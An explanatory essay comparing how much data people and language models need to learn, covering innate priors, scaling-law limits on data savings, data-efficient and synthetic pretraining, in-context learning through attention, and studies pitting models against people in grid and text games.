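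Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, developed the idea about loss functions in his interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He calls it a personal hunch. Machine learning tends to use simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. He suggests that evolution may have produced many specialized ones, which switch on for different parts of the brain at different stages of development and together form a curriculum.

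A difficulty is that genes can't refer to things our ancestors never met. Marblestone takes his answer from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex and a few other structures, and a mostly innate part that steers the learning. For example, the innate part makes a baby flinch when something small and dark rushes at it. Circuits in the learning part then learn to predict the flinch from whatever else the brain represents at that moment. Over time the word "spider" comes to predict the flinch too, so a sentence can set off a reaction that evolution tied only to a moving shape. An innate sense of shame could become attached to a learned idea like "a scientist I admire" in the same way.

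In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Marblestone uses a 2012 computer model to illustrate how little might need to be innate. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave the model a built-in detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion, and it labelled whatever caused the motion as a hand. With a face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it could then work out where a person was looking.

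The biological evidence is suggestive. A disproportionate share of the cell types in the mouse brain is in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering, as we would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. In young songbirds, neurons that release dopamine respond to whether a note comes closer to the tutor's song. Marblestone concedes that the theory's details are far from validated. None of this evidence measures how much an innate reward reduces the experience needed to learn, which we need to know to explain sample efficiency.

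Artificial agents give slightly more direct evidence, at least for curiosity. EMPA failed many games without its planned exploration. The LessWrong essay notes that Agent57, a program rewarded for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark, including some in which ordinary programs hardly ever found a reward. Such rewards therefore make hard games learnable, but a high final score doesn't show that the program learned as fast as a person. According to the essay, Byrnes doesn't think reward functions account for most of the gap either. He attributes it mainly to a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

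Sutskever reaches a similar view with a different argument. He told Patel that evolution may well have given us a great deal of prior knowledge for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but that language, mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have "better machine learning, period", meaning a better general learning method rather than a complicated prior for each field. Patel says a person can learn to operate a robot arm in hours, which is some evidence for the same view, though that person also draws on a lifetime of using their hands.

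Sutskever's argument is strong against specialized inherited priors, since evolution did not give anyone a prior about programming languages. It is weaker against general priors, because the assumption that similar things behave similarly helps in algebra as much as in a platform game. People have also had years of school and language by the time they start programming, and mathematics and programming languages were invented by people, presumably in forms that people could learn. As for the idea that people learn by a better method, researchers have proposed many learning rules modelled on the brain. Gwern observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that all of them have performed worse than the standard training algorithm for neural networks, or at best about as well. The brain's own rule is still unknown, so this is evidence only against the rules tried so far.

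### What childhood could have added

If the genome holds little of the prior, the rest must come from experience, most obviously through the eyes. The LessWrong essay recounts an estimate that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave at Harvard in 2024. He multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years. The result is about 1.15 million gigabytes, or 57 times the size of a text corpus of ten trillion tokens at two bytes each. By age twelve, the ratio is about 170.

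The essay corrects both numbers in the division. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second on average, not 10 bytes. The two eyes see largely the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% instead of doubling the total. Together they carry 12 million bits a second, so a twelve-year-old has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, which gives the fifteenfold ratio mentioned earlier. Counting the text's storage space instead of its information lowers the ratio to 4.

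Even 15 is probably too high as a measure of what a child can learn from, because the estimate accounts for compression in the retina but not for the redundancy Gwern points to. He adds that small models learn images and sound easily, and that estimates of the information in a picture or a clip usually come to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Sutskever believes that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

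The more serious objection is that people born without sight or hearing are about as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes estimates from memory that vision makes up over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%, so people born blind go without most of it. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million words he allows for a hearing person's childhood. Gwern is more guarded, writing that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

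The strength of this point depends on how much information the other senses provide, and estimates of that conflict. If vision supplies 99% of sensory information, as Byrnes estimates, a child blind from birth receives about a seventh as much information as the text corpus contains. The LessWrong writer guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body together might add as much as vision, in which case a blind child would still receive about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. Both estimates are rough, and Byrnes says he hasn't checked his.

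The objection shows that sight isn't necessary for intelligence, and it makes it hard to believe that intelligence rises steadily with the number of bits received. Experience could still be important. A blind child handles objects, drops them, moves among them, and hears or feels what happens. These experiences could teach the child much of what Dubey and colleagues' players relied on, and other people's descriptions of what they see can supply some of the rest.

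Children choose what to look at and what to try, so the quality of their experience may matter more than its quantity. Gwern agrees that a learner who chooses well can need far fewer examples, in theory few enough to explain the whole gap in sample efficiency, but doubts that children choose well. They will watch the same video hundreds of times, and they explore a new game much less systematically than adults do.

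A cleaner test would give a network the same early experience as a young animal and then compare their abilities. Gwern mentions an experiment of this kind, in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. He lists it among the cases in which networks learn about as well from small amounts of data as animals or people do. Nobody can raise a child that way, so researchers can only infer how much of what people know is inherited and how much comes from experience.

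## What pre-training gives a model, and what it costs in data

A language model's prior is easier to trace, because developers choose everything that goes into it. Before training, the weights are random numbers and the network treats all tokens as about equally likely. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, that means 16 bits of surprise per token. The LessWrong essay against Byrnes gives a rough figure of only 4 bits per token for English, and pre-training has to remove most of the difference.

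### How predicting text builds a prior

An untrained network trained only on the six freight orders would have to learn from them that digits represent quantities, that a sign keeps its meaning from one order to the next, and that certain letters stand for cities. It couldn't learn all that from six orders, and would at best memorize them. After pre-training, a network with the same architecture and training algorithm can often complete the seventh order correctly.

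The difference comes from the variety of the training text. A web corpus mixes recipes, court rulings, computer logs, forum arguments and many other sources, each with its own regularities. The passages aren't labeled by source, so to predict well the network has to infer the source from the opening lines and continue in the same manner. The best possible predictor for such a corpus is a Bayes mixture in which each source starts with a weight equal to its share of the text. Having to recognize a format that makes up 1/1,000 of the corpus therefore adds at most 10 bits of surprise.

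A real network only approximates this mixture. It can also handle formats that appeared in no source, like the freight code, to the extent that they recombine familiar parts such as arrows, abbreviations and lists of quantities.

Pre-training also gives fine-tuning a better starting point, because the weights already respond to words, syntax and topics, and a few more training steps can adapt them to a new task. The LessWrong essay claims that the same architecture can look "astronomically inefficient" when trained from scratch and remarkably efficient from a strong base, both in context and with LoRA. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The essay's evidence is that models can read the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface once and then use the interface correctly, or pick up a codebase's conventions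 within a session. These are everyday observations, not a controlled comparison of one network with and without pre-training, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, because an untrained network can't read the documentation.

### The price of a better prior

Researchers estimate what this prior costs by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula to their final errors. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model:

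L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error per token on new text, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model and the corpus become, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results.

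The exponent b determines how fast the data penalty shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Hoffmann and colleagues found b = 0.28, which means each halving of the penalty takes about twelve times as much text. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 and got b = 0.366, or about seven times as much text per halving. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to newer models and text and got 0.435, or about five times as much.

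A larger model can reach the same error with less text, but the formula implies a limit to this saving. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model that is 1% larger and trained on 1% less text needs about the same compute. This multiplies the size penalty, P, by about 1 − a/100 and the data penalty, Q, by about 1 + b/100. At the best split of a fixed amount of compute, such a change gains nothing, so the two effects must cancel. That gives aP = bQ, or P = (b/a)Q, and the two penalties add up to Q(1 + b/a).

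Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow until it equals the old total, Q(1 + b/a), with no increase in error. Because the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^b, the developer can cut the text by a factor k for which k^b = 1 + b/a. The largest possible saving is therefore

k = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a data penalty of 0.10 goes with a size penalty of 0.082. If the size penalty fell to zero, the data penalty could rise to 0.182 without changing the total, so training would need 8.5 times less text.

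| Fit | a | b | Largest saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Newer models and text, 2026 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He rounds the limit to ten and says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The three fits support this, since b differs by more than half between them but the limit barely changes. The extremes of Qin and colleagues' uncertainty ranges give a limit between about 6 and 13.

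### Does the size of the brain explain the gap?

The LessWrong essay uses the same formula to argue that people learn from little data partly because the brain is so large. It counts each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, as one parameter. That is about fifteen times the rumoured ten trillion parameters of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. A developer who is short of computing power divides it between parameters and text in the proportion that minimizes the error. Evolution could add synapses by using more energy, but a lifetime contains only so much experience. The essay concludes that the brain ended up with an enormous number of parameters and very little data, which wastes computation but suits a learner who can't get more data.

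The formula supports the direction of this argument, but the effect it predicts is small. A model with fifteen times as many parameters as a compute-optimal one could reach the same error with about four times less text, and one with a hundred times as many could do so with five or six times less. In the raw counts, the smallest ratio between a model's text and a person's was about 11,000. A model with unlimited parameters, trained on the 270 million tokens that Patel's estimate allows for a childhood, would reach the same error as a compute-optimal model trained on 2.3 billion tokens. At the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model would have about 115 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

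A synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter. The essay cites a simulation in which it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron, which would make the brain's equivalent parameter count much larger than its synapse count. It also cites Byrnes's reply that much of this complexity probably isn't useful, just as engineers describe a transistor with 22 parameters although it serves only as a switch. Either way, the limit of 7 to 8.5 already allows for a brain of any size.

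In his comments on the essay, Byrnes concedes that the picture of the brain as a gigantic language model "hangs together", but he thinks it is wrong. He argues that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Patel concludes from the scaling formula that people must be on a different curve. That follows if the formula holds far beyond the models it was fitted to, but there are several reasons to be cautious about assuming it does.

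The limit applies only to a compute-optimal starting point. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that developers who expect a model to get heavy use train a smaller one on more text, because it is cheaper to run. Such a model has a larger size penalty to remove. If it uses the same training computation but has ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the formula allows a saving of about thirty times, still far below 11,000.

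Size could matter more in self-driving cars, where the network has to fit into the vehicle. According to the essay, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. That is several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. If driving follows a similar law, the network's loss can never fall below E + A/N^a, however many miles the company records, and each further improvement takes ever more data as the loss approaches that floor. This could explain a good part of the contrast between the few dozen hours a teenager needs and the billions of miles driven by Tesla's fleet. However, the formula describes text, and the essay doesn't cite a fitted law for driving.

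There is also evidence that the formula overestimates how well large models perform when text is scarce. Because it adds the two penalties separately, it predicts that halving the text harms small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, with many passes over the text, and found that having less text harmed the large models more. Extra parameters therefore help less when text is scarce, so a brain-sized network trained on a child's 270 million tokens would do even worse than the formula predicts, at least with ordinary training.

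Finally, the formula assumes that the model sees every token once and that the training recipe stays the same. A developer with little text and a lot of computing power can change both. Gwern, who has proposed a way to make very large networks generalize more like people, is also betting that a different kind of training would do better than this curve predicts.

### Getting more out of the same text

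The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text again. Qin and colleagues account for this in the formula by replacing D with D + ηD', where D' is the number of repeated tokens and η is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. This value starts near 1 and falls as repetitions accumulate, so their total contribution levels off. By their fit, for a model of 600 million parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition helps at most as much as fresh text about four times the size of the corpus. For a model of 3 billion parameters, the limit is about twice the size of the corpus, though this figure extrapolates beyond the largest model they trained. The trend suggests that repetition helps least at the scale of the leading models.

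After enough repetitions, a network starts to memorize the text, and its predictions on new text get worse. Methods that discourage this are called regularization. A common one is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it remains useful. Xu and colleagues trained a model of 257 million parameters repeatedly on 100 million tokens. Its error on new text was 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with a much stronger setting that they found by tuning.

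They then made the model predict each passage a second time from a copy with random tokens hidden, so that it would rely less on incidental details such as an unusual name. This *masked-input regularization* reduced the error further at every model size, from 3.347 to 3.317 at 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that it helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

Another method is to train several models separately and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. In 2025, Stanford researchers combined ensembling with repeated passes over the text, strong regularization and larger models. They expected this combination, trained on 200 million tokens, to reach the same error as their ordinary recipe would with 5.2 times as much text. A single model trained to imitate the ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of the size.

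The largest claimed saving in data comes from the slowrun, a benchmark that gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of web text and almost unlimited computation. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained on that text, matches a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This is the company's own figure, and its significance depends on how well the company tuned the standard model. The tenfold saving is slightly above the limit of 8.5, which is possible because the formula has no term for ensembles or regularization. Together, the ten models have 180 parameters for every token of text, about 3,600 times the usual proportion.

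Researchers can also have a model rewrite the training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model that already benefited from repeated passes over the data and tuned weight decay. Adding 32 rephrasings of each document cut the data needed by a further factor of 1.48. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document, to make one very long document, raised that factor to 1.80.

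The reduction in data from rewriting doesn't count the text used to train the model that did the rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rephrasings and explanations, and its developer reported about 15 trillion tokens of training text for its model family, 75,000 times what the small model started with. Kim and colleagues argue that they aren't simply passing on the larger model's knowledge, and they expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same text as the small model, given enough of it. They didn't test this because a generator trained on 200 million tokens would hardly be able to follow instructions.

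| Addition to ordinary training | Distinct text used, in tokens | Estimated saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, strong regularization, larger models and ensembles together | 200 million | 5.2 times |
| Ensemble of ten models in the slowrun | 100 million | 10 times |
| Masked inputs, on top of strong weight decay | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times |
| Rephrasings, on top of repetition and weight decay | 200 million | 1.5 times |
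| Inserted explanations, on top of repetition and weight decay | 200 million | 1.8 times |

If the slowrun's tenfold saving multiplied fully with the savings from masking and inserted explanations, the total saving would be about 23-fold. That is optimistic, because the methods all work partly by preventing memorization. Even a 23-fold saving would only shrink an 11,000-fold gap to about 470-fold.

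All these experiments were also small. The LessWrong essay describes one encouraging result at a larger scale, from a method called Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. The method finds pairs of similar documents in a corpus, trains a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and adds the output to the training text. The writer model learned from the corpus itself, although an outside model found the pairs. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters and training runs of up to a trillion tokens, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that twenty times as much distinct text would have brought.

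### Models with a child's allowance of words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from about as much text as a child gets. Its organizers use 100 million words as a round figure for a child's exposure by the age of thirteen. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules. In the larger English track, a model may train on a corpus of 100 million words and read a billion words in total, counting repetitions. In the smaller track, it may train on 10 million words and read 100 million, or ten passes on average. By Frank's estimates of how much speech children hear, a child would take between ten months and eight years to hear 10 million words.

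On 8 September 2026, a model by Yang and colleagues led the public leaderboard for the smaller track with an overall score of 42.25. They built it with an autonomous research system called Qiushi Engine. The best entry by anyone else scored 41.80. Each overall score averages nine measures on different scales, including how well a model's estimate of how unlikely each word is explains the time people take to read it, so the score is not the percentage of a language that a model has learned.

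The separate measures are easier to interpret. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare picked the grammatical sentence of a pair about 67% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a text described objects being moved around, the models correctly said where things ended up in 17% to 29% of cases. On everyday physical questions they scored 36 to 41, where guessing would give 37.5. They had evidently learned some grammar and almost nothing about how physical objects behave. Children learn that mostly by handling things, and the competition's word limit doesn't count that experience.

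The comparison doesn't include scores for children, so we can't use it to measure how far the models lag behind them. It does show that current methods can't produce anything like a competent speaker from ten million words. Some competition entrants tried curricula, which present simple text before difficult text, but these brought little improvement, according to the LessWrong essay.

### A prior without real text

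If a prior is mostly a set of expectations about structure, developers might be able to build part of it from artificial data, which a program can generate without limit. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with grids of coloured cells in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A small network with random weights serves as the rule that updates each cell at each step, based on its neighbours. Each sequence comes from a different rule, and the researchers keep only sequences that are neither too regular nor too chaotic, judged by how well a standard program compresses them. To predict the next part of a sequence, a model has to infer the hidden rule and apply it.

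Lee and colleagues trained language models on 164 million tokens of these sequences before ordinary training. The models then predicted text up to 6% better, as measured by perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between), and reached a given level up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good web text instead helped less. According to the LessWrong essay, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention weights, which a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens. This suggests the models had learned something general about using context.

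Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments and found a 5.4% improvement. They then changed only the scale of the random numbers that represent the tokens before training. The model without the artificial data improved by 9.0%, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. Much of the gain had apparently made up for a poor starting point, which a developer could fix simply by changing that scale.

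They then compared several kinds of preliminary training at equal computation. Besides the cellular automata, they used sequences of nested brackets, an artificial language in which the model must look up the value of a name, and ordinary computer code. If 5% of the computation is used on brackets, for example, that has to help more than using it on more text or on more passes over the same text. No artificial stage beat natural text alone at predicting new text in any of these comparisons. This was true both with only 100 million tokens of text, where the alternative was repetition, and for a model of 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. A few scores on other tests rose at the smallest budget, but a preliminary stage of ordinary web text raised them about as much.

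When Stern and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and gave the artificial stage extra computation, the brackets and the cellular automata still helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, even compared with the best starting weights. By a billion tokens the gain had disappeared. The researchers chose the two smaller amounts to match human exposure to language, so these methods do help somewhat at a child's scale if the extra computation isn't counted. That experiment didn't test using the extra computation for repetition instead, which did better in the equal-computation comparison.

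The models also forgot what they had learned in the artificial stage, and their error on the artificial sequences began to rise as soon as training on natural text started. The same happened with computer code, although many of its tokens also occur in ordinary text. Mixing 5% of the artificial data into every training step prevented the forgetting, but it didn't significantly improve prediction of natural text for every kind of data. Stern and colleagues tested only models below a billion parameters, so larger models might benefit, but they found no sign that any of the artificial methods scaled better than plain text.

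Two other projects use no natural text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), one network writes short computer programs and a second learns to predict their output. The first network earns a reward when an output would move the second further in the direction it has recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty alone wouldn't work, because random noise is as hard to predict as anything can be and teaches nothing. The second network's error on real text, images and speech fell steadily with more computation, at rates comparable to those of models trained on natural data. Progress was much slower when the programs were drawn at random instead of written by the first network.

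A comparable rate of improvement doesn't mean a comparable level of performance. Cowsik and colleagues also chose their training settings by checking the error on web text and DNA, which gave the networks a little information about natural data even though neither trained on any.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, built an explicit prior over possible languages. Each artificial language is a network of 8 to 32 nodes with random connections and rules. At every step the nodes update one another, and the states of eight of them determine the next byte. Some nodes change only every few steps, which gives the output the long-range dependencies found in real text. A transformer of about 300 million parameters trained on 150 billion such bytes and never saw the same language twice. Since memorizing a language was useless, its best strategy was to infer the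 current one from its beginning.

The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia in six languages. After a million bytes, its prediction loss had fallen from 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, or a hundred hours of listening at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour. The model also learned from its context to count and compare numbers.

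The fall from 8 bits makes the result look larger than it is, because PPMd, a compressor that only keeps statistics on which bytes follow which, achieves most of the same reduction. On source code, PPMd needed 1.82 bits per byte and the model needed 1.54. On DNA, PPMd needed 2.09 and the model needed 1.94. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings of their prior by how well it transferred to natural language. They acknowledge that the model's predictions are still worse than those of language models trained on trillions of tokens. Predicting Wikipedia well also wouldn't show that the model understands it. Still, all the real language the model ever used was in its context, and it got better at predicting that language without any change to its weights.

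## Adaptation within the context

Ordinary language models, like Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's, can learn from text in their context, such as a pasted manual, example or correction. A component called attention makes this possible.

### How a model reads its own context

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each attention layer, the network multiplies the list by three matrices of weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information is relevant to the current token, the key describes what a token can be matched on, and the value is the information that token passes on. The network stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed in a key-value cache.

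To process a new token, the network scores how well its query q matches each stored key k by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each score by the square root of d, the length of the lists, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the stored values v, weighted by those shares:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

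Suppose d is 4 and the query's scores with three stored keys are 8, 2 and 0. Dividing by the square root of d, which is 2, gives 4, 1 and 0, and the exponentials of these are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the output consists almost entirely of the first token's value.

In the freight example, the model stores the six solved orders as a few hundred keys and values in its cache. When it reaches the `~` in the seventh order, its query can match the keys from earlier uses of that sign and retrieve what it meant there. The weight matrices stay the same throughout, but the additions to the cache are enough to change the model's answer.

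Researchers measure this kind of learning by averaging the prediction error at each token position over many documents. At the start of a document, the model has only its prior. A thousand tokens later, the context contains the subject, the names and examples of the author's habits, and the average error is lower. Plotting the error against position gives a learning curve in the sense used earlier, with tokens of context in place of examples.

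### Why larger models learn faster from context

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's error falls along a power law as context accumulates, and that it falls faster in larger models. If a small model's error fell from 5 to 4 over a document, for instance, a larger model's might fall from 4.5 to 3. The larger model starts with a lower error and also gains more from the same text.

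Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that trained models on cellular automata) write in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* that nobody fully understands why. They suspect that depth matters, meaning the number of layers through which a model can pass information in sequence. The simplest evidence is the induction head, a circuit that continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it. In one attention layer, the model records, at each token, which token came before it. In a later layer, it looks for tokens that came right after an earlier copy of the current one, and predicts the same continuation. This takes at least two attention operations, because the second has to search the records made by the first. When lookups form a chain, with each answer serving as the key to the next, the number of layers needed appears to grow at least with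 the logarithm of the chain's length.

Other researchers have found more elaborate methods that also need multiple layers. Some models compress a few examples into a single list of numbers that represents the task, then apply it to a new input. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that multilayer transformers could imitate several steps of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, on simple line-fitting problems while their own weights stayed fixed.

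These results show what depth allows, but much of the evidence comes from small networks or artificial tasks, so they don't establish that a leading model reads a manual in any of these ways. A larger model's error might instead fall faster because the model has a better prior. If it has stored more formats, subjects and kinds of rule from pre-training, it can find the right one from fewer lines of text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding depth without adding stored knowledge, and Lee and colleagues' experiment, described below, comes close to doing this.

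Learning an arbitrary association is harder for a model than recognizing a familiar one. Wei and colleagues had GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, label film reviews "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative". After 32 examples, it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Eight models and 32 people in the same games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models newer than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The models, five from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek, write out a chain of reasoning before they act. The human data came from 32 adults who had learned the same kind of grid games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. The games are written in the language that EMPA's designers used, and include fetching a key while avoiding monsters, herding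 lemmings to safety and catching birds that flee.

People saw coloured squares with abstract symbols. Models received text listing each object's colour and position, the score, anything the player was carrying, and how the last attempt had ended. Neither group was given the rules, though the models' instructions described grid games in general and included hints on discovering rules. The model's context kept every move and the reasoning it had written at each step.

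One run by DeepSeek V3.2 illustrates learning in the context. At the start, the model had not identified which object it controlled. It chose "up", the dark blue object moved up, and it concluded that this was its own figure. After its first win, it inferred that winning had probably required carrying the orange object to the green one. Later it touched a gold object, died, and concluded that gold might be an enemy despite its name.

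Botos and colleagues compared speed by counting the steps each player took before first winning a level. They took logarithms of the counts and calculated how far, on average, the values in a player's distribution would have to move to match the human distribution. If the logarithms are natural, which fits the reported median step counts, a distance of 0.28 corresponds to a typical factor of 1.3 in steps, and 3.07 to a factor of about 22.

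| Player | Distance from people in steps to first win | Median steps for each later win | Levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | 75% |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |
| EfficientZero, which learns a simulator of the game and plans in it | 3.22 | 40 | not given as a total |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was the model closest to people. The two deep reinforcement-learning programs took far longer because they had to learn each game by changing their weights. In the key-and-monsters game, Double DQN took a median of 23,940 steps to get its first win, compared with 62 for people and 54 for V4-Pro. The researchers tried 256 configurations of each program for every game, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

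However, the step counts leave out levels that a player never won, so a model that wins only the easier levels can look quick. V4-Pro wasn't among the three models that won the most levels, and the third of those won 55%, so its human-like speed was measured on about half of the levels or fewer.

Botos and colleagues also give two win rates for DeepSeek V3.2, 65% and 87%. The 65% is 70 wins out of 108 levels, from twelve runs of nine levels each. The 87% is the average of the win rates on seven games, and these rates seem to count only the levels that the model reached. For example, the model played one game in a single run and has a 75% win rate on it, which is impossible with nine levels but would fit three wins in four levels reached.

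Neither 65% nor 87% is quite comparable with people's 75%, which covers all 1,728 levels participants faced. People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, but a model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next. A model that got stuck on the fourth level therefore never reached the last five. The 65% rate is too low for a fair comparison because it counts those unplayed levels as failures, and the 87% rate is too high because it leaves them out.

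Models were also worse than people at using what they had just discovered. After winning a level, people typically won it again in 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The smaller Qwen models often repeated their winning route move for move, including detours, even when their reasoning had included a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less and DeepSeek's models almost never did, so it can't fully explain why all eight models needed more steps than people.

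Turning off written reasoning, which left only past observations and actions in the context, cut DeepSeek V3.2's win rate from 65% to 18% and the largest Qwen model's from 55% to 19%. This change removed both the reasoning before each move and the record of earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Botos and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity roughly ten times better than the reinforcement-learning programs' activity did, though the correlations were still small, at most about 0.1. They cleared the context before each measurement, so the match concerns how models and people represent a scene and is not evidence of how they learn.

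Colour names hide what the objects are but leave the logic of the game intact, so a model trained on thousands of descriptions of keys, doors and monsters can still guess, as people can, that something must be fetched and taken somewhere. The games are also public, and Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control what was in the models' training data.

### Games that break common sense

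Li and colleagues reduced that problem by inventing 20 text games with hidden rules that often contradict expectations. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players get a goal and a list of possible actions, and the game responds in text. They play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each, and may use what they learned in earlier plays. The five hardest games count three times as much in the averages.

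Each score is a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible result. The peak is a player's best score across the plays, and the mean is the average. Learning gain is the difference in score between the last few plays and the first few, and learning slope is the average improvement per play.

Eleven models played through OpenCode, a harness, which is software that controls what a model sees and carries out its actions. OpenCode also gives the models a command line and files. For comparison, 21 to 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code.

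| Player | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope per play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| All students, on average | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

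The best students had higher top scores than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading model in the test, but the model had a higher average score per play. This is consistent with students being more willing to try something that might fail. Students did better in games that reward a new strategy, such as one about fusing gems, while Opus 5.5 did better in games that need long sequences of correct steps or exact calculation, where it could also write programs.

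The best-student row, though, combines the peak scores of up to twenty people, because Li and colleagues picked the student with the highest peak separately for each game. Choosing players by their peaks also favors lucky ones. If 25 equally good players had peaks that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 21 points, the best of them would on average finish about 41 points above the group's mean, which is as large as the whole difference between 43.6 and 84.3. Students surely differ in skill too, but the study can't show how much of the gap is due to skill. Each model's peak, by contrast, is an average over three separate trials.

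The average student scored below ten of the eleven models on both peak and mean score. The results support only the claim that the best of two dozen people can still find better strategies than any model tested. They don't show that a typical person learns such games faster than a leading model.

Even that narrow claim depends on the harness. Claude Opus 5 reached a peak of 81.8 and a mean of 62.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, compared with 74.5 and 53.8 in OpenCode. The peak for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when it was run in OpenAI's harness. These gains are larger than the 4.2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the best students, and Li and colleagues didn't report results for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

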